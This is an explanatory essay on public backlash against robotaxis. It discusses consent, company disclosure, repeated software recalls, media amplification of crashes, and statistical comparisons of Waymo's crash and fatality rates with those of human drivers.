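Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but pedestrians and road workers have no say in whether one drives past them, and the company collects the fare. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that California gave the danger to construction workers as a reason for barring Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026.

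Critics often describe this as an experiment on the public. A 2019 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *Arizona’s revolt against self-driving cars should be a wake-up call*, argued that the "public shouldn't be guinea pigs in this Silicon Valley experiment". Reed's teaching case, *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, calls it an experiment "that few of us have consented to join".

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, has developed the argument furthest. His *Who Killed Elaine Herzberg?* (2020) recounts how Uber's test car killed Herzberg in Tempe as she walked her bicycle across a dark road at ten at night. In a 2019 lecture in Vienna, Stilgoe said that "innovation without permission" had shaped the short history of self-driving cars, according to an account by the host university (BOKU, 2019). He added that companies' demonstrations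 make the cars look safer and more sophisticated than they are. If so, even people who welcome the tests may not know what they are agreeing to. Stilgoe would let testing continue, but he wants society to learn from it as well as the software. "Governing these technologies in the public interest means improving social learning," he writes in an article on self-driving cars.

One objection is that nobody asks pedestrians to consent to human drivers either. Learner drivers practise on public roads, and taxi firms also make money while putting bystanders at risk. If a robotaxi is less likely to hit a pedestrian than the car it replaces, the pedestrian has lost nothing by not being asked. Waymo told an Austin television station that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do (quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*).

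Consent matters more when average risk falls but one group's risk rises. Suppose human drivers on certain roads injure 90 vehicle occupants and 10 road workers a year, and robotaxis would injure 30 occupants and 15 workers. Total injuries would fall by more than half, but the workers' risk would rise by half. The workers could reasonably object, and the lower total would not answer their objection. For this reason, Koopman (2024) includes avoiding "risk transfer to vulnerable populations" in his list of lessons for the industry. There is no sign yet that robotaxis are hurting road workers in this way. According to Rivers, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents that led to its November recall.

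Psychological research partly supports the argument. In 1969 Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from imposed hazards that bring the same benefit. Slovic and colleagues note that later surveys found that factors such as familiarity, control and fairness also mattered. Lack of choice may therefore be one reason people object to robotaxis, but it is unlikely to be the only one.

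Lack of consent also can't easily explain why opposition jumps after a failure, since people hadn't consented before it either. But a failure can provide evidence that a company knew about a danger and left other people to bear it. In late 2025, after Waymo cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, authorities in Texas asked the company to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman accused the company of "choosing to continue to put school children in avoidable danger". A low overall injury rate does not answer that accusation, which is about the company's decision on a hazard it already knew of.

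### Nobody to question

When a robotaxi crashes, there is no driver for the police to question or for a court to strip of a licence. Yoshida and Koopman are scornful of the industry's habit of calling the software responsible for safety, "as if a computer can be 'responsible' for anything."

Companies can be punished when their autonomous vehicles fail. Regulators can fine a company or take away its permit, and victims can sue it for far more than most drivers could pay. A robotaxi also records its surroundings in more detail than a driver can remember, and human drivers sometimes lie to the police. But the company holds the recordings, so the public usually has to rely on the company's account of its own failure. The public has reason to doubt such accounts after California regulators found that Cruise had been "less than truthful" about its 2023 crash, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous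 Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

Waymo, like Cruise, has faced complaints about disclosure. After the San Francisco power cut, a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argued that Waymo "should be much more forthcoming" about incidents. It mentioned the stalled cars, two pets that Waymo cars had killed, and an undetected stowaway in a car's trunk. Government records don't always provide the missing information. In November 2026 NHTSA referred to "a large number of reported incidents" with school buses, but the total was hidden from the public, according to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

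Secrecy gives people a reason to react more strongly to the failures they hear about. In the invented example, the chance of a flaw is 18% after one failure and 68% after two. Someone who knows of one failure and suspects that the company has kept quiet about another should put the chance somewhere in between. Such a suspicion is plausible. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* counted 13 events listed in Waymo's June 2026 recall over construction zones, although only one had attracted much news coverage.

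If this is part of what drives the backlash, companies can reduce it without making their cars safer. In a 2024 list, Koopman recommends that they publish what went wrong and what they changed, and state in advance what standard the software must meet before release. An honest company would then face less backlash after a failure than a secretive one with the same safety record.

### Fixes that reach every car

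Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, because a company can correct a mistake in every car it owns, while a person who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) compares robotaxis to new drivers and describes how their operators learn from each error. If the fix works, the failure that prompted it is weak evidence of how the cars will behave afterward.

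The school-bus fault shows that software updates can both spread and correct an error across a fleet. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses, and in August 2025 it released software that changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting behind a stopped school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). No taxi firm could retrain 3,000 human drivers in twelve days, but the update that introduced the fault had spread through the fleet just as efficiently.

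The correction may not have worked. NHTSA opened a review of it in November 2026 because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after the update. Developments Today's *Austin’s school-bus incidents have become a test of autonomous learning claims* reports that an official in the school district's police department said human drivers often learn from a single ticket, while the automated system did not seem to be learning from its updates.

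However, a review does not by itself establish fault. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny, so later changes may have worked even though the first did not.

Koopman counts three cases, involving school buses, floods and construction zones, in which Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and then had further incidents. The flood case is harder to judge from the company's filing, which describes only one event before the recall. But Waymo says there that it responded with "additional" restrictions, which suggests that some were already in place. In *Quick Fixes Aren't Working for AVs*, Koopman and Yoshida argue that announcing a solution and later admitting further problems is a poor way to build public trust.

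The invented example shows why the reliability of fixes matters. One failure raised the chance of a flaw from 5% to 18%. If a fix has a 90% chance of removing the flaw, that figure drops to about 2%, and people have less reason to worry than before the failure. If the fix has only a 50% chance of working, the figure drops to about 9%, which is still nearly double the original. People who have watched several fixes fail have good reason to discount the next one.

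### How to tell whether the view is right

If people are responding to information, they should react strongly to kinds of failure they have not seen before and weakly to crashes that the car did not cause. The response to Wuhan fits, since that kind of failure was new. People should also react more strongly when a failure recurs after the company has announced a fix, and California's freeway ban came after such a recurrence.

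Experiments are a better test of this view, since almost any failure can look informative in hindsight. If people condemn a driverless car about as harshly when another driver caused the crash as when its own software did, they are not responding to evidence about the software. The view would also be less plausible if trust stayed low through a long period without similar failures, or if people reacted more strongly to a gruesome but uninformative crash than to a harmless one that exposed a fault in the whole fleet.

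Another test of whether the backlash is reasonable is how people react to other companies after one company's failure. Waymo's rivals run different software, so a fault in Waymo's code is only weak evidence about their cars. It would still make sense to trust other companies somewhat less if they share a weakness, such as the dependence on a remote link that may have stopped the cars in Wuhan, or if the failure shows that regulators missed something.

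## The view that news media, officials and organised groups enlarge the backlash

Most people hear of a failure only if somebody publicises it, so even one that reveals a serious weakness in a whole fleet may worry almost nobody. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why accidents that experts consider minor sometimes cause huge public reactions. They argued that information about a hazard passes through many people and institutions, each of which can strengthen or weaken it. If so, the size of a backlash depends partly on journalists, officials and campaigners.

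### Social amplification

The idea comes from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives a signal, alters it and sends it on. Kasperson and colleagues call the people and bodies that do this with risk "amplification stations". Scientists, news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends can all be stations. For a robotaxi failure, the sequence would run roughly like this:

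1. A car crashes, stalls or drives somewhere it should not.
2. Journalists pick this event out of many and choose which details to stress.
3. Groups interpret it in the light of values and interests they already have.
4. Officials respond with a hearing, an investigation or a ban.
5. Journalists cover the response, and more people take an interest.

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 followed most of this sequence, and the city supervisor's call for a hearing gave reporters something new to cover.

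Heavy coverage can raise fear even when it is balanced, because reassuring claims may not cancel out frightening ones. Public disputes between experts can also raise fear, because people may conclude that nobody really understands the hazard. A company that tries to calm the public by contesting every criticism may therefore prolong the worry.

The effects can spread beyond the producer at fault. Kasperson and colleagues describe how Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese, because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers welcomed the recall at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. A strong response can also increase the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted nuclear reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown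 and startup are the riskiest phases of operation.

Society can also play down a risk, as Kasperson and colleagues think it did with smoking and driving without a seat belt. Ordinary road deaths seem to fit this pattern. The contrast Slotkin complains about may therefore come as much from neglect of human-driven crashes as from excessive attention to robotaxis.

Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts, so "amplification" in their theory does not mean exaggeration. Their theory overlaps with the view that the backlash is reasonable, because it includes signal value among the mechanisms of amplification.

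*Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, supports the basic theory. It concludes that these social processes substantially shape an event's impact, but that they vary systematically with the characteristics of the risk. This suggests that journalists and campaigners can't turn just any event into a scare.

### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how a public fear can reinforce itself. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When some people voice a fear, others recall examples more easily, consider the danger more plausible and voice the fear themselves.

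People join such a cascade for two reasons. Some lack their own information and rely on what others appear to believe. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein point out that the first group is not irrational, since learning from other people is often sensible. However, a hundred neighbours worried by the same news report provide only one piece of evidence.

They illustrate the second reason with an imaginary resident of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that became notorious for buried chemical waste. When the story breaks, she thinks the press is overreacting, and some of her neighbours agree. As the sceptics fall silent, she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious to everyone else, and eventually joins in.

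Some experimental evidence suggests that retelling increases alarm. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite a 2015 study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk they described grew in the retelling. Repetition can also make a claim seem more authoritative. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, describe an informal blog post in which the AI Incident Database called fraud with deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study".

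Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". They say that many, perhaps most, of these people believe their own warnings, and that their campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Cascades can also suppress concern about a serious danger.

### Crashes that other drivers caused

Early on 26 July 2026 a car on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and ran into a Waymo robotaxi in the opposite lane. This comes from Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, as summarised in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The report lists the pedestrian as seriously injured and says a Waymo passenger alleged a moderate injury.

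ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) named only Waymo in the headline, but gave the company's explanation beneath it. MyNewsLA's *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026), published about fourteen hours later, left out the explanation and, citing police, placed the critically injured person inside the Waymo. If the company's account is right, MyNewsLA's headline blamed the wrong car and misidentified the victim. The police were still investigating when both articles appeared, so reporters had little besides Waymo's account to establish who was at fault.

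Two headlines the following month were more careful. In Dallas, a car hit a man and threw him into the path of a Waymo. The headline of CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) gives the events in the right order, although the web address of the accompanying video describes him as "struck by car and driverless Waymo". In Denver, a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, and police cited the human for following too closely. The headline of Metzger (2026), *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, includes the police finding that the Waymo was not to blame.

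Even so, a rear-end collision between two human drivers would hardly have been worth an article. A reader who skims the headlines will repeatedly see "Waymo" and "crash" together, and may remember that better than who was at fault. But editors have some reason to cover these crashes, because robotaxis are new and people reasonably want to know how they cope with other drivers' mistakes.

Other people may cause most robotaxi crashes. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found that the Level 4 cars it examined were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. A newspaper that covered a random sample of robotaxi crashes would therefore mostly report other people's errors.

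Reporting on human-driven crashes has a different slant. *Editorial Patterns in Bicyclist and Pedestrian Crash Reporting*, by Ralph, Iacobucci and colleagues, analysed 200 local news articles about crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists and found that the coverage subtly but consistently blamed them, according to Streetsblog San Francisco's *Six Ways the Media is Still Blaming the Victim* (2019). A related experiment found that even small differences in framing changed how readers interpreted a crash and which policies they favoured, according to Streetsblog San Francisco's *Hey, Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019). If reporters lead with the robotaxi in stories about automated vehicles and with the pedestrian's behaviour in stories about human drivers, readers will compare the two unfairly even if every sentence is true.

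Some of the selection happens before journalists are involved. People report crashes with a Waymo to the police and insurers more reliably than minor crashes between human drivers, according to The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. Federal rules also require companies to report crashes in which the robotaxi played little part. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a stationary Waymo. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, classes this as a serious-injury crash involving a Waymo in its entry *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. IIHS researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes they examined because the reports were duplicates, or because the crashes happened off public roads or would not normally have been reported to the police,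 according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

Crash counts of this sort can produce alarming headlines. In July 2026 a transport research programme at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans published a report on what robotaxis would mean for New York. They found that Waymo's cars were involved in fewer injury crashes overall than the city's existing for-hire cars, but had 1.5 times the rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The second finding made the headlines, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. A rate based on involvement can include crashes like the one in Miami Beach, so it doesn't show how many people the robotaxis themselves would hurt.

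### Whether robotaxi crashes get more coverage

News coverage could mislead people about how dangerous robotaxis are. Suppose robotaxis drive 5% of the miles in a hypothetical city and have 10 injury crashes, while human drivers cover the other 95% and have 950. Per mile, the robotaxis have one-fifth as many crashes. If local news reports every robotaxi crash but only one in 50 crashes by human drivers, it will run 10 stories about robotaxis and 19 about human drivers. Someone who judged by stories per mile would think robotaxis were ten times as dangerous as human drivers.

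Many people assume that real coverage is skewed in this way. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) predicted "disproportionately outsized media coverage" of crashes with autonomous vehicles, but did not measure any coverage. In May 2018 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, complained that a Tesla crash that broke someone's ankle was front-page news while about 40,000 American road deaths a year got almost no coverage. Within hours, news broke that the crash was linked to Autopilot, according to Jalopnik's *The Problem Isn't Media Coverage Of Semi-Autonomous Car Crashes*.

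To test the assumption, researchers would need to count stories per crash for both kinds of car, matching the crashes by severity and place. The closest studies don't make this comparison. King (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Fatal Automated Vehicle Crashes?*, examined local news reports of 202 fatal Tesla crashes, not driverless-car crashes. The word "fire" appeared in 30% of cases, and King warned that heavy reporting of such details could harm the public's view of Tesla's safety. But in a smaller database by the same team, 26% of fatal Tesla crashes involved a fire, against 3.3% for conventional vehicles, so reporters may have mentioned fires about as often as they happened.

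Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports, with the collisions that companies must report to California. From 2019 to early 2025, the database never had more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The two counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and allowing for reporting delays did not raise the correlation much. The comparison is imperfect because the database also includes incidents outside California and some involving driver assistance. It still suggests that most collisions never become news and that the number of stories is a poor measure of the number of collisions.

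In some places, crashes don't dominate the news about driverless cars. Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles. A media coverage analysis*, collected 2,921 articles from popular news sites in the European Union in 2024 and 2025. The tone was mostly neutral, and the biggest peaks in coverage followed company announcements. On 11 October 2024, after Musk unveiled Tesla's planned Cybercab, the sites published 53 articles, compared with a daily average of 4.6. But Europe had few robotaxis in those years, and so few crashes of its own to report, which makes this weak evidence about San Francisco or Wuhan. Good news can also get national coverage in the United States. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers.

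### Groups with something at stake

Several groups have reasons to publicise a robotaxi's failures or to play them down.

| Group | Stated concern | Example of action |
|---|---|---|
| Professional drivers | Jobs and road safety | In 2023 the Teamsters union backed a California bill to require a human operator in heavy driverless trucks; the governor vetoed it |
| City politicians | Residents have no say over the cars on their streets | After a Waymo killed a well-known shop cat in October 2025, a San Francisco supervisor proposed asking the state to let counties vote on driverless cars |
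| Fire departments | Cars block fire engines and enter emergency scenes | In August 2023 San Francisco's fire chief told state regulators about 55 such incidents that year |
| Police | Officers have no driver to ticket | In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, publicised their stop of a Waymo after an illegal U-turn |
| Rival companies | Their own technology is safer | Days after Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Waymo's chief executive expressed confidence that a Waymo could have handled the situation |
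| Robotaxi operators | Human drivers cause too many deaths | In July 2023 Cruise ran full-page newspaper advertisements calling humans terrible drivers |

In California the state issues robotaxi permits, and cities have little power to refuse them. Publicity is one of the few tools available to city politicians who oppose the cars, so they have a reason to play up every incident, including those that provide little evidence about human safety, such as the death of a cat. Their complaint that residents have no say is still fair, and would be even if the cars never failed.

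The unions' opposition did not begin with a particular accident. The Teamsters' bill came before the Cruise crash of October 2023. In Wuhan in 2024, people worried about the jobs of taxi drivers, who faced competition from robotaxis whether or not the vehicles were safe. An accident probably matters to such groups mainly because it gives them a larger audience.

The view that organised groups distort the risk fits fire departments less well. They have a stake in the issue, but their crews see the problem at first hand, and a robotaxi that delays a fire engine may never appear in crash statistics. When a fire chief brings 55 incidents to a regulator, the public hears more about robotaxi failures, but it also learns about problems missing from the companies' safety figures.

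Companies' publicity can make a later failure look worse. Cruise ran advertisements comparing its cars with bad human drivers, and three months later one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Waymo may have protected its own reputation with its statement after the Uber crash, but it also told the public that a better car might have avoided the death.

### Attacks on robotaxis

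Pictures of burning robotaxis can look like the most extreme form of backlash against accidents, and some attackers do mention accidents. In Chandler, Arizona, people threw stones at Waymo's test vans, slashed their tyres or otherwise attacked them at least 21 times in about two years up to the end of 2018. One man, who had pointed a revolver at a van's safety driver, told police that he hated the cars and brought up the pedestrian Uber had killed, so he had transferred his anger at Uber to Waymo.

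The best-known later attacks are harder to connect to a failure. On 10 February 2024, a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo, and someone threw a firework inside that burned out the car. A Waymo had hit a cyclist in the city four days earlier, and the Cruise crash had happened four months earlier, so anger about accidents may have played a part. But the motive is unclear, and the crowd might have attacked any empty car that could not drive away.

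In June 2025 people burned several Waymo cars in downtown Los Angeles during protests against federal immigration raids. The cars were expensive, unoccupied and easy to trap, and they carried cameras whose recordings the police could request. The attacks seem to have come from anger at the authorities, and perhaps at technology companies, and had little to do with how well the cars drove.

Other people have disabled the cars without damaging them. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, shortly before state regulators voted on whether to let the companies expand. They objected to surveillance, to cities built around cars, and to robotaxis blocking buses and emergency vehicles. Because attacks and sabotage reflect a mixture of grievances, counting them would be a poor way to estimate how much an accident had reduced trust.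 They can still add to the backlash, since each one gives journalists another story about trouble involving robotaxis.

### Which failures spread

Many Americans were already afraid to ride in a driverless car before Uber's test car killed someone in 2018, so amplification of accidents can't be the original source of the fear. Publicity about crashes also may not reach everyone. Ohio State University's *Nearly Half the Public Thinks Autonomous Vehicles Are Less Safe*, a student page and so a weak source, quotes a 2021 poll report as saying that news of Tesla's crashes had "failed to break through to the general public". Many of the people who distrusted the technology had apparently not heard about those crashes.

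News coverage of incidents also fades. Abraham and colleagues found that media-reported incidents rose sharply after the Tesla death in 2016 and the Uber death in 2018, then returned to their usual level within six to twelve months. A burst of news could explain a sudden fall in trust, but a decline lasting years would need continuing incidents or some other cause.

The harder problem for this view is explaining why only a few failures cause a national reaction when journalists, unions and city politicians are always present. Novelty may be the reason, since a hundred cars stopping at once is more newsworthy than another minor collision. But novel failures are also more informative, so Wuhan getting more attention than Zhuzhou fits both this view and the view that people respond reasonably to new evidence.

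Comparing similar failures in places with different politics could help separate the two views. If organised groups enlarge the backlash, the same software fault should cause more trouble for a company in a city with strong drivers' unions and hostile politicians than in a city without them. If people are responding only to what the fault reveals, the reaction should be much the same in both cities. Crashes like the one in Los Angeles in July 2026, which revealed almost nothing about Waymo's software, offer another test. If trust fell among people who had read only the headlines, but not among those who knew what had happened, that would be good evidence that the coverage was responsible.

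## How safe driverless cars are, and what waiting for safer ones costs

Waymo's cars are very probably safer, in terms of measured risk, than the drivers they replace. It is much harder to say the same of its competitors, because Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a national crash rate.

### Waymo's record

Waymo (2026) reported in June that, over more than 220 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has since extended the comparison on its safety page to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026.

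| Result of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Air bag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

All three rows include crashes that other people caused. The 95% reduction compares about three serious crashes involving Waymo's cars with the roughly 58 that average drivers would have had over the same distance. With so few Waymo crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone.

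Waymo's researchers build the human column from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven little. They then weight each area by how much Waymo drives there, so if the cars do a third of their driving in a dense city centre, that centre's crash rate makes up a third of the benchmark. For the middle row, they also adjust for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

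Fair comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers should also use crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. When two human drivers hit each other, the police record one crash, even though both drivers crashed. A robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its own cars. Americans had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure makes it look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

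Waymo's researchers have published this method in a peer-reviewed journal. Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Their 2025 paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

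Insurance claims show similar results. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over about 25 million miles. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent car models, so Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from having newer cars.

Waymo was involved in all of those studies. The best independent check is the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, which used a different method. Its three researchers read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They decided that only 159 of the 736 crashes, from all companies, would or might have been reported. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel, over about 50 million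 miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent than for human drivers.

The advantage varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though Waymo had just two crashes there.

The comparison in San Francisco also depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the city, while the IIHS rates imply 76% fewer. The two sources' rates differ far more for human drivers than for Waymo. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, because the IIHS used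 the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars work. Even using the higher of the two rates for Waymo (0.67) and the lower one for humans (1.27), Waymo has about half as many injury crashes per mile.

Waymo's advantage in injuries comes partly from carrying fewer people. Of the 64 cars in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty, and their crashes were less likely to injure anyone. Waymo replies that air bags inflate in empty cars too, and that its reduction in crashes that inflate an air bag is just as large.

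The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A careful, sober driver is a harder standard to beat, and nobody has good data on how many miles such people drive. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) quotes David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, as saying that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That qualification seems about right, because the record comes from a few cities, on ordinary streets, with hardly any snow.

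### Why deaths are harder to judge

Fatal crashes are so rare that even Waymo's 271 million miles provide little evidence about how often its cars cause them. Rafe and Das cite 36,640 traffic deaths for 2025. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. But a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would still have about a 5% chance of driving that far without a death.

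This is an instance of what statisticians call the rule of three. If *p* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

Driving *n* miles without a death shows with 95% confidence that a fleet's true death rate is below *p* per mile if a fleet with rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. That chance is e^(−*pn*), which falls to 0.05 when *pn* is about 3, so the fleet must drive about 3 ÷ *p* miles without a death. If *p* is the human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance is about 250 million miles.

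Kalra and Paddock made this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the American research institute RAND. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09, they got 275 million miles. They estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo now covers that distance in less than a year and a half.

The rule assumes that nobody dies. Each death pushes the target further away, as the same method shows for a human rate of 1.09:

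| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A comparison with human drivers has to include deaths that the robotaxi did not cause, because the human death rate includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault. The IIHS researchers found no reported deaths in driverless-car crashes between 2021 and 2024. But Waymo can no longer claim to have had no fatal crashes, because in August 2026 a man died in Dallas after another car threw him into the path of a Waymo.

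A different human benchmark changes the answer a good deal. The IIHS data include 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is twice the national death rate, partly because a crash that kills one person often involves two drivers, and partly because the data exclude freeways, which are safer per mile than other roads. On this benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show that the cars are less deadly than human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over their 271 million miles. One or none would be good evidence that they are less deadly, but two or three could still be luck.

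Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It counts fatal crashes as serious crashes, of which there had been about three by the end of June. Under its counting rules, it can therefore have had at most about three fatal crashes by then, unless it could not get the police report for some crash.

Measuring the death rate of driverless cars precisely would take far longer than showing that it is below the rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%. At Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, about 50 million miles a quarter, that would take more than forty years.

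Waymo's engineers gathered other evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replacing one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one writer objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore such evidence. The writer argues that nobody would build a car without taking precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had, but accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

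Waymo's low rate of serious injuries is another reason to expect fewer deaths, but it does not prove that there will be fewer. Waymo's cars have had about 180 injury crashes in all. A rare fault that killed three people would add less than 2% to that count, but it would equal the number of deaths human drivers cause over the same distance. Koopman complains in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that the industry is "declaring victory" before it has statistical confidence about deaths.

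### Companies that publish half the figures

NHTSA collects crash reports but not mileage, so most American operators don't supply the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The IIHS researchers counted 53 crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, between 2021 and 2024, and judged that ten of them might have been worth reporting to the police. The sample also includes crashes in supervised testing. Zoox's crash rate would be about the same as Waymo's if it drove 8 million miles in that time, no better than a human driver's if it drove 2.5 million, and more than twice a human driver's if it drove 1 million.

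Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that robotaxis were roughly ten times safer than human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Baidu says Apollo Go has driven more than 390 million kilometres and has an "excellent safety record", but Gasgoo's account gives no number of crashes and no human benchmark. Ten times safer would be a 90% reduction, which is in the range that Waymo reports, so the claim is not absurd, but nobody outside the company can check it from the distance alone.

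Outsiders know least about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis. The service opened after the period that the IIHS researchers studied, so even their crash counts do not include it. Crash rates for Tesla's driver assistance are no substitute, because a human supervises that system.

Waymo's record is weak evidence about any of these companies, because crash rates can differ widely between driverless services even in the same city. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with human drivers, using mileage that California collected during the early driverless services in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human drivers over about a million miles, while Cruise's cars crashed far more often than both over about three-quarters of a million miles.

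This also weakens an argument in Slotkin's New York Times article, which *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes. Doctors sometimes end a trial early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo, and Slotkin thinks driverless cars have reached that point. But a successful trial only justifies using the drug that the doctors tested, so one company's safety record doesn't justify using a competitor's cars if nobody has measured their safety.

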